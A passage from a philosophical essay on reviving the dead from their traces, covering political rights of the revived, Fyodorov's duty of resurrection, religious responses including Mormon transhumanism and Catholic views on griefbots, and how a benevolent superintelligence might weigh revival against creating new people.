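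A waiting period before voting, like the residence requirement for naturalisation, would give newcomers time to learn. It would also let the living write the rules about revived people while none of them could vote on those rules. In the meantime, elected representatives of the revived could have a veto over them. Alternatively, the revived could be given a fixed share of seats. If the town's 100,000 revived residents elected a third of its council and the 10,000 others elected the rest, each revived resident's vote would carry one-twentieth of the weight of a neighbour's. That might be tolerable for one or two elections, to prevent a sudden takeover, but a permanent arrangement would make the other residents a ruling caste.

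Any voting restriction should expire automatically, because the people it excludes can't vote to end it and those it favours may never want to end it. Local self-government might suit some groups better, for instance a district where people from 1950 run their own schools. Residents would need to be free to leave, and children there would need the same rights as children elsewhere.

None of these arrangements would represent people who have not yet been revived. Voters could decide to stop reviving people at Edith's generation, and no one who died earlier would have a say. A legislature could appoint someone to speak for them, much as a court appoints a guardian for a child, but first it would have to decide whether the dead have any claim to be revived.

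## Do the living owe the dead their lives back?

Nikolai Fyodorov, who died in 1903, would have told that legislature that every dead person has a claim on everyone alive. He worked as a librarian in Moscow for 25 years, and his followers published his main writings after his death. Dostoevsky came across his ideas in 1878 and wrote to one of those followers to ask whether the dead would literally return in bodies. Fyodorov did mean a bodily return. He called the work of bringing the dead back the common task and thought humanity had nothing more important to do.

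### Fyodorov's argument

Chepurin and Dubilet (2023), in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, trace Fyodorov's argument to the droughts and famines of 1876–1880 and 1889–1891, which colonial rule and capitalism made far deadlier. He concluded that nature is a force that kills people and that modern civilisation was helping it. Nature sustains a species by constantly replacing its members, and he thought humans had copied this pattern and called it progress. Each generation thinks itself better than the last and accepts the deaths of earlier people as a condition of its own comfort, an attitude Fyodorov called "generational egoism". He wrote that "progress is true hell", and he believed the proper human task was to lead the victims of progress out of it.

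Fyodorov also thought modern life made the dead easy to forget. Marx had complained that peasants driven off their land lose their livelihood. Fyodorov added that they also lose the ground where their ancestors are buried, and with it the means of doing their duty to the dead. He thought the socialists' remedy didn't go far enough, because they wanted to end the inequality between rich and poor but not the one between the living and the dead.

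According to *Nikolai Fyodorov* (Dobieszewski, 2012), Fyodorov thought that the living share the guilt for their ancestors' deaths even though they did not kill them. He therefore read the commandment not to kill as an order to raise the dead. In his view, humanity had given up open cannibalism but still practised a "covert cannibalism" by excusing death as part of the natural order and doing nothing about it.

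Many of Fyodorov's readers already expected God to raise the dead. In response, he distinguished *voskresenie*, the resurrection that believers await from God, from *voskreshenie*, the active raising of the dead, which people have to carry out. Dobieszewski explains that Fyodorov considered Christ's own resurrection beyond human understanding but took the raising of Lazarus as an example to follow, with God working through people and people using science. Fyodorov hoped to recover the scattered particles of the ancestors' bodies, whereas revival from traces would use only information about the dead.

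Without its religious parts, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The living owe their lives, and much of what they live on, to people who are now dead.
2. They enjoy these things in places the dead have left, so they live at the expense of the dead.
3. People who accept death when they could work to undo it share responsibility for it.
4. Only giving the dead their lives back would pay this debt.
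5. So the living must work to bring back everyone who has died.

The argument works only if the revived woman is the same person as Edith. If she is someone new, giving her a life doesn't repay Edith, just as giving money to a creditor's twin sister doesn't settle a loan.

Step 2 is doubtful even if the revived woman is Edith. Edith's daughter grew up after her mother died, but she hardly benefited from her death, since she would have been better off if Edith had lived. The accusation fits much better when made against the heirs of a plantation owner who worked people to death. Fyodorov could answer that the earth would have had no room for the living if nobody had ever died. But someone who rents a flat after the previous tenant dies has not taken it from him. Step 3 also needs weakening, because nobody in 1880 knew how to revive anyone. People then could at most have been guilty of failing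 to look for a way.

### Gratitude and repair

The living might still owe revival to the dead who helped them, out of gratitude. Edith fed and taught her daughter for fifteen years. If Edith had lived to seventy and needed a kidney, her daughter would have had more reason than a stranger to offer one, and if revival became affordable, the daughter would have a similar reason to pay for it. But a grateful person can usually choose what to give in return, as when a pupil thanks a good teacher by teaching well.

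Some parents also did little to earn gratitude. Dobieszewski describes how guilt towards the fathers competes with a feeling that they did not do their duty either, and died "too easily", leaving their children to face death alone. In Fyodorov's scheme, God makes up for this as the one father who does not fail. Without God, it is hard to see why a man should feel he owes revival to a father who beat him and then left. Babies who died before doing anything for anyone have no claim to gratitude, although they lost more of life than Edith did.

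Philosophers who write about historical injustice have studied duties to the dead in more detail. Michael Ridge argued in 2003 that people can still make amends to dead slaves themselves, for instance by benefiting the descendants the slaves cared about. Lukas Meyer writes of surviving duties, which rest on rights that people had while alive and which still bind others after their deaths. He thinks the living can respond to past wrongs partly through symbolic acts, such as public commemoration.

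These proposals are for a world where nobody can compensate the dead directly. If revival restored the original person, that would become possible. A man who died of overwork at thirty on a sugar plantation could have decades more life, and could say for himself whether he also wanted land or an apology. I find this a better argument for revival than gratitude, since other people's wrongdoing took the man's life and a monument can't give it back. But the argument applies only to people who were wronged, and only if someone has inherited the responsibility. A state or company that profited from slavery may still exist, but the descendants of a medieval robber probably owe his victims nothing.

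### Rescue

A duty of rescue would cover far more people. Someone who can pull a drowning child out of a pond should do so even if he owes the child nothing and did not push the child in. This may be the defensible part of Fyodorov's reading of the commandment, because letting someone die when you could easily save her can be seriously wrong even if it isn't murder.

Whether revival counts as a rescue depends partly on whether the harm of death lies entirely in the past. Revival is also less urgent than saving a living person in danger, as long as the dead person's records are safe. If a hospital can either treat a girl who has malaria today or revive one who died of it in 1850, it should treat the living girl, because somebody can still revive the other one later.

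Putting urgent needs first could postpone revival forever if some people are always sick. But people do not follow this rule so strictly in other matters. They restore old churches while some patients go untreated, and few think it wrong to spend anything on this. A rich society that had met most urgent needs could therefore have a duty to begin reviving people before it had cured everyone.

### Relationships and promises

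Franchitti (2026), in *I Owe It To Her*, tries to explain why bereaved people feel they owe something to the person they have lost. She defines an obligation as holding between two people, and critics say a dead person cannot be one of the two because the dead no longer exist. She considers treating what remains of a dead person, such as their projects and relationships, as a kind of posthumous person, but grants that this collection of things may be too strange to have moral status.

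In Franchitti's preferred answer, close friends and relatives commit themselves to each other's interests, understanding that some of those interests will outlast them. When one dies, the other remains committed unless something cancels the commitment. Franchitti accepts that this may not be an obligation in the traditional sense, but argues that it still binds the survivor and exists because of the person who died. The dead person's tastes still guide the commitment, so a friend would try to bring purple flowers to the grave of someone who loved purple and hated yellow.

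Part of this account assumes that a person's interests outlast the person, an idea Feinberg himself abandoned. Franchitti could drop that assumption and say, as Pitcher would, that the friend is committed to what the woman wanted, while she was alive, to happen later.

Franchitti does not discuss revival, but her account clearly applies to it. If Edith had longed to see her daughter grow old, or if the daughter had promised to bring her back if anyone learned how, the daughter would have a strong reason to do it. In the version where Edith asked to stay dead, the same kind of commitment requires her sister to leave her dead. The account cannot support a duty to all the dead, because it covers only people who knew each other. Edith's daughter never met her great-great-grandmother, and by the time revival is possible, almost none of the dead will have anyone alive who loved them.

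### Reciprocity between generations

The philosopher Janna Thompson argues that people who ask their successors to respect their wills, keep their treaties and look after things they valued must accept similar demands from earlier generations. By this reasoning, a man who hopes that someone in 2200 will revive him cannot consistently refuse to help revive those who died hoping for the same thing. But someone content to die once has asked nothing of the kind from his successors. Edith left no instructions, so she asked nothing of her successors either.

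Revival would also reverse the usual dependence between generations. Earlier people can leave later ones a ruined climate or a large debt, and later people can do little to them in return. If revival worked, earlier people would depend on later ones for their lives. Reciprocity might fail when it was most needed, because a generation that had abolished death would no longer need its successors to revive it. Its members could gain something from the revived, who would become their neighbours and could work with them or resent them. That would give them a reason to treat the revived well, but a weaker reason to revive them at all.

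### Does the duty pass from one person to everyone?

Apart from rescue, these reasons leave out most of the dead. Turchin gives a short argument for including them. He agrees with Fyodorov that reviving the dead is part of our obligation to our fathers. A woman revived alone would have the same obligation to her own parents and other dead relatives. He concludes "by induction" that everyone who has ever lived should return, and maybe even animals.

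In mathematics, a proof by induction shows that something is true of the first number and that, whenever it is true of one number, it is true of the next. Applied to Edith's family, the argument would be:

1. Edith's daughter ought to revive Edith.
2. Anyone who has been revived ought to revive her own parents.
3. So Edith ought to revive her parents, they ought to revive theirs, and so on back.

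The argument does not show that Edith's daughter must revive all these people. If Edith owes her mother a life, her daughter does not take on that obligation by reviving Edith, just as a doctor who restarts a man's heart does not take over his mortgage. Edith, newly awake and without money, couldn't revive her mother, and nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Edith's daughter may have to help for a different reason, because Edith needs company, but a friend could sometimes meet that need as well as her mother could.

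The chain of duties can also break. A woman may owe nothing to a father who sold her. If Edith's mother had refused revival, nobody should wake her, so she would never acquire a duty to wake her own parents, though another of their children might.

If children revive only their parents, the chain never reaches a woman who had no children, or a boy who died at two. Turchin also mentions other relatives, and including them helps close this gap. A revived mother would probably feel more bound to bring back the baby she lost than to bring back her own father. If the duty runs from parents to children as well, the chain can go up to a shared ancestor and down again to almost anyone. That ancestor need not be very distant. Thirty generations back, a family tree has more than a billion places, which is more than the number of people then alive, so many ancestors must fill several places each. A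 passage in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Nikolai Fyodorov on Resurrection* calls on each person to recognise that he is "a son of all the deceased fathers".

However, kinship this wide gives Edith's daughter little reason to revive any particular medieval farmer. Suppose that her duty to each parent has a strength of 1 and that the strength halves with every further generation. An ancestor *n* generations back then has a claim of 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup>. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> places in that generation, so its combined claim is always

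2<sup>*n*</sup> × 1/2<sup>*n*−1</sup> = 2.

Ten generations back, each of the 1,024 places in her family tree has only 1/512 of a parent's claim, but if claims can be added together, that generation matters to her as much as her two parents do. Yet each ancestor earned her gratitude separately, and it seems odd that a thousand people to whom she owes almost nothing could together have the claim of a mother and father. If each person instead owes the full duty to her own parents, it never weakens, but it then depends on everyone in between being revived and accepting it.

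The chain also does not go back forever. Only a creature that can understand a duty can have one, so the chain would end soon after it reached ancestors who could not understand duties. If animals should be revived, it must be for some other reason, such as their own welfare.

Under the new-person assumption, the induction fails at its first step, because the woman who wakes owes Edith's parents nothing for raising Edith. She may still miss them terribly. Her makers might consider creating likenesses of them to comfort her, but each likeness would be another person with needs of its own.

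### A debt to nobody?

If Edith returns, she can receive what her daughter owed her, but until then nobody is waiting for it. Meyer and Franchitti would both say that the duty began in Edith's lifetime, through a right she had or a relationship she was in. That explains her daughter's duty, but not why anyone would owe the same to a Roman farmer, who had no relationship with anyone now alive and perhaps no right against them.

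Thompson's account has an advantage here, because a state or a church can last for centuries and keep its commitments. But no Roman institution promised to revive that farmer. A duty to him is easier to understand as a duty of rescue, which requires only that the rescuer can benefit him. If revival really brings him back, he will be there to enjoy the benefit.

### What the living could refuse

The 109 billion dead outnumber the 8 billion living by more than thirteen to one. If each revival cost a year of one person's income, reviving everyone at once would cost each living person more than thirteen years' income. Spreading the work over time would reduce this burden, because revived people could help. Suppose every adult paid for one revival every twenty years and each revived person did the same once settled. The population would double with each round, reaching 128 billion after four,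 so eighty years would be enough to revive everyone. This calculation ignores births, deaths, and where everyone would live. Fyodorov expected many of the ancestors to settle on other planets.

Besides money, he wanted science, industry and religion all directed to the common task. Dobieszewski reports that he also ranked a person's duties as a son or daughter above those of a parent. Taken strictly, this ranking would put a dead grandmother's claim before a hungry baby's. That is very hard to accept, since the grandmother can wait and might well have chosen to feed the baby first herself.

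The living also have a claim to lives of their own. Fyodorov denied that the task would sacrifice anyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov (1829—1903)* quotes his maxim that one should live "not for oneself nor for others", to which he added that one should live with everyone and for everyone. But a woman who would rather write songs than revive her ancestors has not agreed to share his project just because he calls it common. It might be fair to make her pay a tax towards it, as childless people do for schools. A tax would leave her most of her time, and judging by the figures above, a modest contribution could achieve a great deal if kept up for long enough.

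### Solovyov's objection

The philosopher Vladimir Solovyov was one of Fyodorov's greatest admirers, and wrote to him in the early 1880s accepting his project without conditions. But in another letter he wrote that physically raising the dead could not be a goal in itself. Raising people who still wanted to devour one another would mean raising humanity at the stage of cannibalism, which he thought both impossible and undesirable. Dobieszewski similarly worries that without a religious purpose, resurrection would become only "a more efficient, a more versatile slaughter".

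Nobody would leave a man to drown because he had a violent temper, and the dead were on the whole no more violent than the people doctors save every day. Making the dead pass a moral test before they could return would also put the living in judgement over them. Fyodorov condemned progress for the same reason, complaining that it "makes fathers and ancestors defendants". Revival would also give people a chance to improve, as prisoners sometimes do after release.

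Solovyov's objection applies more strongly to the revivers than to the dead. A country at war might revive its ancestors to use them as soldiers, and one that still practised slavery might revive them as slaves. Until a society can protect the people it revives, it has a good reason to wait, even if it owes them their lives. Waiting is compatible with much of what Fyodorov wanted, since he too thought people would have to learn to live as kin.

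### Remembering the dead and keeping their records

Someone who rejects every argument for revival can still think Edith's daughter should remember her mother honestly and look after her letters. Neither duty depends on whether anyone could make a revived person, or on whether that person would be Edith. Franchitti thinks grieving is partly learning new ways to care for someone out of reach. Visiting a grave or finishing a mother's quilt can be one of these ways. Such acts need not be second-best substitutes for bringing her back, although Fyodorov would have thought them insufficient.

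People can remember an individual only if somebody knows who she was. Even when nobody knows a Roman farmer's name, archaeologists can handle his bones with care and museums can keep his tools. A duty to preserve remains and belongings therefore extends to many people whom no one can remember.

Preservation also keeps revival possible without committing anyone to it. Scanning Edith's two hundred letters would take an afternoon, while Turchin's simulation of all human history would need an AI with the energy of a star. Even people who think revival unlikely, or doubt that they owe it to anyone, could scan the letters. Preservation is more urgent than revival, because paper rots and the last people who knew Edith will soon be dead.

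The duty has exceptions. A woman who asked her family to burn her diary has a stronger claim over it than historians or future revivers do. If Edith had made her sister promise that nobody could ever rebuild her, her sister might have to burn the letters, because sealing them in a box would not stop a later archivist from reading them.

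## How do religious traditions judge technological resurrection?

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, the largest Mormon church, keeps microfilmed birth, marriage and death records in a vault inside a granite mountain near Salt Lake City. Its free website holds information on some eight billion names. *The Mormon Archive's First Ten Thousand Years* (Bialecki, 2025) quotes a 1979 Church circular that described the vault as the place where a billion people "live". Members use the records mainly to baptise their ancestors, but some hope they will also help to bring those ancestors back. Many other believers would consider this presumptuous, or would deny that anyone brought back this way had received what their religion promised.

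### God working through people

The Mormon Transhumanist Association brings together Mormons who hope for technological resurrection. Fourteen people founded it in 2006, and it had over a thousand members by 2020. Transhumanists want to use technology to escape the limits of the human body and mind, including death. Most transhumanists are atheists, but the association's members declare in the *Mormon Transhumanist Affirmation* that science and technology are among the means God has ordained for bringing about resurrection. The association does not speak for the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

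Lincoln Cannon, one of its founders, argues that God will raise the dead through human work. Cannon (2019), in *How to Raise the Dead*, gives most of the argument, and the premise about technology comes from *Mormonism Mandates Transhumanism* (2017):

1. Scripture promises that Christ will raise the dead.
2. Jesus also told his followers to raise the dead, and Peter and Paul each did so.
3. Trust in God without action is dead, so believers may not simply wait.
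4. God's prescribed means include technology. In the Book of Mormon, for example, Nephi builds a ship.
5. So believers should work towards raising the dead by technology.

In *Resurrecting Nikolai Fyodorovich Fyodorov*, Cannon (2007) finds the same idea in Fyodorov, who wrote that God does everything "not only merely for man, but also through man".

Most believers already accept something like step 3 for medicine, since few think that praying for a sick child excuses parents from calling a doctor. But a duty to heal the sick doesn't establish a duty to raise the dead. In Matthew's gospel, Jesus gives his twelve disciples the power to heal before commanding them to raise the dead, and a critic can say that no laboratory has received that power. Cannon also quotes Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, on what God ordained to let people redeem their dead. Smith wrote those words in a letter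 about baptism, so he probably didn't mean rebuilding bodies.

Giulio Prisco, who writes about religion and technology, also believes that God wants people to resurrect the dead through science. In Turing Church's *Nikolai Fedorov and technological resurrection, revisited* (2025), he suggests that a new religion based on this idea, or old religions that adopted it, would do a lot of good. He describes technology as the process of turning what ought to be into what is, and resurrection as its ultimate achievement. His view assumes that everyone ought to come back, which his critics deny.

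In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the physicist Frank Tipler tried to derive universal resurrection from physics. He argued that the universe would one day collapse and that intelligent life could draw unlimited computing power from the collapse. The final state, which he called the Omega Point and identified with God, would then recreate everyone who had ever lived. Physicists mostly rejected the theory, and George Ellis called the book "a masterpiece of pseudoscience" in his review for *Nature*. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which makes the collapse look unlikely. Even if Tipler's physics were right, a theologian could deny that a simulation at the end of time is the resurrection God promised.

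### An offer the dead can refuse

Latter-day Saints believe that everyone needs baptism and that only someone with a body can receive it. When a person has died without it, a living member, often a descendant, is baptized in their name. Joseph Smith had a personal reason to welcome this practice, because his older brother Alvin had died before the Church was founded.

According to The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Baptisms for the Dead* (2023), a baptism for the dead is valid only if the dead person accepts it in the spirit world, and the Church does not add the dead to its membership records. The transhumanists' affirmation includes a similar condition, that exaltation should respect people's "wills, desires, and laws" unless these are oppressive. Cannon (2009), in *We Should Resurrect the Dead*, hopes that baptising the dead will lead members to work against ageing and eventually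 to resurrect the dead.

However, the two practices differ in when the dead can refuse. If the Church is right, Alvin already exists as a spirit and can turn down the baptism before it affects him. Unless Edith left instructions, she can turn down a revival only after the reviver has woken her. The precedent therefore supports offering the dead a choice, but not reviving them to offer it.

A rite for the dead can cause offence even when it is meant only as an offer. Members of the Church baptised Jews murdered in the Holocaust, contrary to Church policy, and Jewish survivors objected. Ernest Michel, whose parents died at Auschwitz, asked the Church to leave the victims alone. The Immanent Frame quotes a report explaining that the baptisms were especially offensive because the victims had been murdered for their religion. Family Tree Magazine (2009) quotes the Church leader Lance Wickman,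 who called such work "merely a freewill offering". Michel replied that baptising a Holocaust victim and then removing the name from the database was "just not acceptable".

The LDS Church promised to stop baptising deceased Jews unless they were direct ancestors of living Church members or their entire living immediate family agreed in writing (Church News, *Church, Jewish group reach agreement*, 1995). The promise proved hard to enforce. *LDS church to warn members of proxy baptisms* (Skoloff, 2012) reported outrage over claims that members had since baptised Anne Frank and relatives of the Nazi-hunter Simon Wiesenthal.

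A reviver could adopt a similar rule and ask every close relative first. But the rule would not protect a Roman farmer, who has no close relatives left to ask. It would also let relatives decide for Edith, though their religion may differ from hers. Undoing a mistake would also be far more serious for a reviver, because removing Edith from the database could mean killing her.

### Does revival take over God's work?

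According to the anthropologist Anya Bernstein, whom Prisco cites, the Orthodox Church considers Fyodorov's views heretical because they give human beings an active part in resurrection. In the Talmud, Rabbi Yohanan similarly teaches that God keeps the keys of rain, childbirth and the resurrection of the dead, and entrusts them to no agent. Yet in another passage Elijah asks for the key of resurrection to revive a widow's son, and God gives it to him in exchange for the key of rain. In the Qur'an, Jesus gives life to the dead, but only by God's permission.

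In these traditions, God can therefore raise the dead through a human being. But the people in these stories are prophets acting with special permission, which a company using computers to revive the dead couldn't claim to have. Cannon responds to the charge of blasphemy by saying that revival is blasphemous to "those who worship death". This doesn't address the objection, since someone can hate death and still believe that only God may reverse it.

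A better reply is that nobody can take an all-powerful God's work away from him. If Edith really returns, God must at least have allowed it. But that doesn't show he approves, since most believers think he also allows murder.

### Copies, souls and a different kind of life

Catholics traditionally believe that the soul leaves the body at death and waits for God to reunite the two. If so, nobody can bring Edith back from letters and DNA alone. A reviver might build a living body, but unless her soul came to it, the result would be a new person or a body with nobody in it. Many Catholics would therefore expect something close to the new-person assumption, even if the copy were perfect.

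Cannon replies that technological resurrection doesn't require the body to create the mind. The body might channel a mind from some other source, as a radio picks up a broadcast. A believer in souls could accept this and hope that a rebuilt Edith would attract the right one. But the reviver can't choose which soul comes, and it might be a newcomer's. Cannon also holds that resurrection requires only enough continuity for a person and her community to recognise her, and adds that you wouldn't know the difference anyway. A newcomer with Edith's memories wouldn't know the difference either, so her confidence that she is Edith doesn't prove it.

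Bialecki noticed that Mormon Transhumanists tend not to worry about whether a simulated ancestor would be the real one. Many of them think our own world may be a simulation, so they regard simulated people as no less real than themselves. He also traces their attitude to Smith's rules for baptising the dead, which required an eyewitness to write down the details so that heaven would record them too. People who already believe that a record can change a dead person's standing may find it easier to believe that a good enough record can bring that person back, though this gives outsiders no reason to share the belief.

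Many Buddhists and Hindus believe in rebirth and would expect Edith, who died in 1950, to have been living as somebody else for decades. In the *Questions of Milinda*, a Buddhist dialogue, the monk Nagasena compares rebirth to lighting one lamp from another and says that the one reborn is neither the same nor another. Reviving Edith from her letters would be like lighting a second lamp. She would then have two successors, one with her memories and the other, perhaps, with the results of her past actions. Neither would be Edith in the strict sense, but the reviver would still have to treat the revived woman well.

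Many Christians would object even if the reviver recovered the real Edith, because the New Testament promises more than another stretch of ordinary life. Paul wrote that the body that dies is perishable, but God raises it as an imperishable "spiritual body". Patheos' *Radical Life Extension?* contrasts that promise with the technological one. In March 2026 the Vatican's International Theological Commission published a document on AI and transhumanism. Xaverian Missionaries' *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) quotes the document's claim that there can be no "trans" or "post" that the newness of Christ has not already integrated. The commission was discussing transhumanism generally, but its claim implies fairly clearly that even if revival gave someone a longer or cleverer life, it would still not be the life Christians hope for.

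The difference between revival and salvation isn't by itself a reason to oppose revival. Lazarus returned to ordinary life, and Christians usually suppose that he died again and still awaits the resurrection Paul described. Surgeons also routinely restore people to ordinary life without offering a substitute for salvation. The commission's worry applies more directly to people who want technology to replace God. Mares (2026) reports its warning that total trust in machines risks replacing the living God with a counterfeit "virtual God".

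### Disturbing and consulting the dead

In the Hebrew Bible, Moses forbids the Israelites to consult the dead. King Saul does so anyway through a medium at Endor on the eve of a battle, and the prophet Samuel asks why Saul has disturbed him by bringing him up. The story contains two complaints against Saul, that he sought forbidden knowledge and that he troubled a man at rest.

The ban on consulting the dead fits revival poorly, because someone who talks to a revived Edith is talking to a living woman, whether or not she is the original Edith. But a reviver who wakes people to get information or advice uses them much as Saul used Samuel, and would wrong them even if no scripture forbade it.

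Revival could also disturb the dead physically, because Turchin's AI would collect DNA from marked graves, among other places. Jewish and Islamic law generally forbid opening a grave without a strong reason. A reviver might argue that saving a life is a strong reason, but a rabbi or a Muslim jurist may disagree because the person in the grave is already dead. If the revived person is someone new, Edith does not benefit from having her grave opened.

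### Imitations that nobody claims to be alive

Religious leaders have recently commented more on griefbots than on revival. In autumn 2026 the Filipino cardinal Pablo Virgilio David criticised American funeral companies that offer an "AI Afterlife". *Cardinal warns against AI recreations of deceased loved ones* (Daily Tribune, 2026) reports that he accepted that some families may find comfort in these services, but asked whether they preserve a memory or create an illusion that nobody has died. He stressed that an avatar "is not the departed person". *AI 'resurrections' test grief's limits* (Damicog, 2026) reports that the Federation of Asian Bishops' Conferences, meeting in Macau in late October, called for pastoral safeguards on AI in general.

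Other Catholics are less certain. Catholic World Report's *Should Catholics use AI to re-create deceased loved ones?* describes reactions to an app by the company 2wai that lets people make talking likenesses of dead relatives. Michael Baggot, a priest who teaches bioethics, thought the likenesses might help people learn from a relative's example but could distort the dead person's legacy with invented conversations. Donna MacLeod, who began working with the bereaved after her daughter died in 1988, was "on the fence". She knew people who kept a dead relative's voice on an answering machine, and she expected many users to try the app without becoming attached to it. She worried most about people already stuck in denial.

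The Catechism, the official summary of Catholic teaching, bans "conjuring up the dead", but Catholic World Report considers it unclear whether the ban covers an avatar. Unlike a medium, an honest griefbot company doesn't claim to reach the dead, only to imitate them. The Catechism's reason for the ban, that such practices conceal a desire for power over other people, might still apply to a son who makes an avatar of his dead father say "I'm proud of you".

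Some Protestants object to griefbots because they make the dead seem present. Juicy Ecumenism's *Dead and Loving It?* (2026) quotes the Christian writer C. S. Lewis, who refused to say that his dead wife would live on in his memory because living was "exactly what she won't do". The article argues that a chatbot, unlike a photograph, answers back as if it were the person.

The Wild Hunt's *Necromancy for Me, Not for Thee* (2026) gives a Pagan reply to Christians who call technological resurrection necromancy. It argues that Catholics kiss the bones of saints and believe that the dead take part in the life of the Church, so the dispute is over who has authority to approach the dead. A Catholic could answer that asking a saint for prayers doesn't summon her or invent words for her. The Pagan reply still works against anyone who claims that Christianity has no dealings with the dead.

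These judgments don't automatically apply to revival. Cardinal David objects to griefbots because a machine that generates responses is not the person who died. If the revived woman is Edith, his objection doesn't apply. If she is someone new, David would be right that she isn't the person who died, but wrong to treat her as a mere machine. Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, is harder to apply. In a passage quoted in BizNewsAsia's *Magnifica Humanitas Encyclical on Human Intelligence*, he writes that AI systems have no experiences, body, joy, or pain. If he means present systems, a Catholic can wait to see what a future reconstruction is like. Someone who extends the claim to every possible computer will regard a revived Edith running on one as another griefbot, and may ignore her when she says she is in pain.

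### Did believers already refuse?

Suppose Edith went to church every Sunday and wrote to her sister that they would both see their mother again in heaven. A secular reviver finds the letter. In it, Edith described what she expected God to do, but she neither permitted nor forbade a reviver to bring her back. Religious people also take medicine, so hoping for heaven doesn't mean refusing a longer life first.

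Some religious beliefs come close to showing whether a person would want to be revived. A monk who wrote that only God may raise the dead was objecting to any human reviver, even if he never imagined the technology. By contrast, Bialecki reports that many Mormon Transhumanists intend to be frozen, and that several have bought family plans. Their faith and their contracts are good evidence that they would welcome revival, though perhaps not a loose reconstruction from their letters. Most believers fall between these cases, and a reviver should look at what each person wrote and did before concluding anything from a baptismal record.

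The reviver should also consider what revival would mean if Edith's beliefs were true. If she is in heaven and the reviver somehow brings her back for a hundred years, the interruption is short compared with eternity. But many Christians believe that a person's chance to accept or reject God ends at death. On this view, someone who died in God's favour has already secured what matters most to her, and a second life might let her lose it. Revival might seem to rescue someone who died out of favour, but in the Qur'an a dying wrongdoer begs God to send him back to do good, and God refuses. A Muslim might therefore worry that the reviver was granting what God had denied.

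A reviver who doesn't believe any of this still can't ignore it, because hypothetical consent depends on Edith's values rather than the reviver's. Nor should the reviver treat her belief in heaven as a factual mistake and ask what she would have said without it. Nobody can show her that heaven does not exist, and an Edith without her faith would be a different adviser about what to do with her life. If she would have thought a second life endangered her soul, that should count as a reason against waking her, though it may be a weak one if, like most people, she never considered the question.

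If the revived person is someone new, Edith's salvation is not at risk, because Edith never comes back. The new person will remember Edith's lifetime of prayer and may wonder whether she herself is baptised in God's eyes.

### A heaven made to order

Turchin would have revived people first wake in a copy of the afterlife they expected. Turchin argues that most people don't expect immortality to mean waking in a strange new world, and that their religious expectations show what they want instead. In a talk to the Mormon Transhumanist Association, Turchin added that different believers would need different afterlives.

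The plan is meant to be humane, since a frightened medieval farmer might take a modern laboratory for hell, and a meadow with angels would calm him. Some care homes for people with dementia have put up fake bus stops, where residents desperate to go home can wait until the wish passes. Many families consider this a kind deception. But it is easiest to defend for residents who would forget the truth if told, whereas a well-made Edith could understand and remember it.

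Turchin's argument is also wrong about what believers want. Edith hoped to be with God and to see her mother, not to live somewhere that looked like heaven. An unconscious figure with her mother's face would give her neither, and she would probably be angrier on discovering the trick than if nobody had tried to comfort her. If the reviver has really brought her mother back, they can have a real reunion without surroundings made to look like heaven.

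Someone would also have to impersonate God or explain his absence. If an actor or a program accepted Edith's worship, the reviver would have tricked her into worshipping something that wasn't God. For a devout Jew, Christian or Muslim, this is idolatry, one of the gravest sins. Someone who committed it unknowingly might not be guilty, but could still be horrified to find out. An atheist reviver might see no harm in this, but would have faked the most important relationship in Edith's life.

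Matching people's expectations would also be cruel to anyone who expected something terrible. If the reviver followed the plan literally, a man who died believing he was damned would wake in hell. Turchin presumably wouldn't allow that, so the reviver would have to give the man a heaven he didn't expect. Someone who expected to be reborn would have to start again as a baby with no memory of the past, which would defeat the purpose of reviving her. An atheist who expected nothing after death would have to be left dead.

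The false heaven might also damage Edith's faith. Once she learns that engineers built it, she may conclude that heaven was never more than that. A fake heaven is no evidence against a real one, but the reviver would have caused her mistake. A truthful reviver would leave her free to believe that God had allowed her a second life before the one he promised. Cannon might even say that a world built by resurrected people could be part of heaven. He could offer Edith that interpretation, but it would be dishonest to let her assume it.

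The reviver can keep much of the comfort without the deception. Edith could wake in a quiet room with a window and a Bible, and someone of her faith could sit with her, if anyone of that faith remained. Some people would need to hear the truth before they asked for it. For example, a Muslim who had expected God to raise him on the Last Day might wake to see strangers standing over him and think the day had come.

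## Should a benevolent superintelligence revive the dead or create new people?

A reviver able to bring Edith back could use the same resources to create a new person instead. According to Turchin, critics of his simulation think this would do more good, because revived people would be badly adapted to their new world and their rehabilitation would take a lot of resources. Edith's daughter can reply that she wants her mother back, but a superintelligent AI that cared about everyone equally would need a different reason to revive Edith.

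### Two ways to spend 1,000 units

Suppose an AI has looked after everyone alive and has 1,000 units of resources left. Reviving a dead person takes 10 units and gives her 80 more good years. Creating a new person takes 5 units, because there are no records to collect and no old habits to unlearn, and gives her 100 good years. The AI can revive 100 people or create 200.

On the total view, an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, no matter who enjoys it, so whether the woman who wakes is Edith makes no difference. Reviving 100 people produces 8,000 good years and creating 200 produces 20,000, so on this view the AI should create new people. The options would tie only if each revival required 4 units, because the AI could then revive 250 people.

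On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for particular people. Creating a happy woman is not better for her, because if the AI hadn't created her, she wouldn't have existed to miss out. On a strict version of this view, if revived people are the originals, 8,000 good years count in favor of revival and none in favor of creation. If revived people are new, no years count in favor of either, which removes the main reason for reviving anyone.

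Many people would prefer something in between. Suppose a year for someone new counts for a fifth as much as a year for someone who has already lived. The new people's 20,000 years then count as 4,000, so reviving the originals for 8,000 years is better. It stays better as long as new people's years count for less than two-fifths as much. But if the revived people are new, the discount applies to them as well, and their 8,000 years count as 1,600. An AI that was unsure whether revival would bring back the originals could weight 8,000 and 1,600 by their probabilities. It should then choose revival only if the chance of getting the originals back was above 37.5 per cent.

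### Should new lives come before longer ones?

In *How much life does a man need?*, Gregory Lewis argues that it is wrong to greatly extend lives, even those of people alive now, and he counts cryonics as one way of doing so. His argument also covers revival from traces if the revived person is the original, since she would get more years on top of her first life.

His first premise is that the universe can support only a finite amount of life. His second is a rule for sharing it out, which gives priority to people whose whole lives contain the least welfare. If *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is the lifetime welfare of person *i*, the value of a world is

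*V* = *G*(*f*<sub>1</sub>) + *G*(*f*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *G*(*f*<sub>*N*</sub>),

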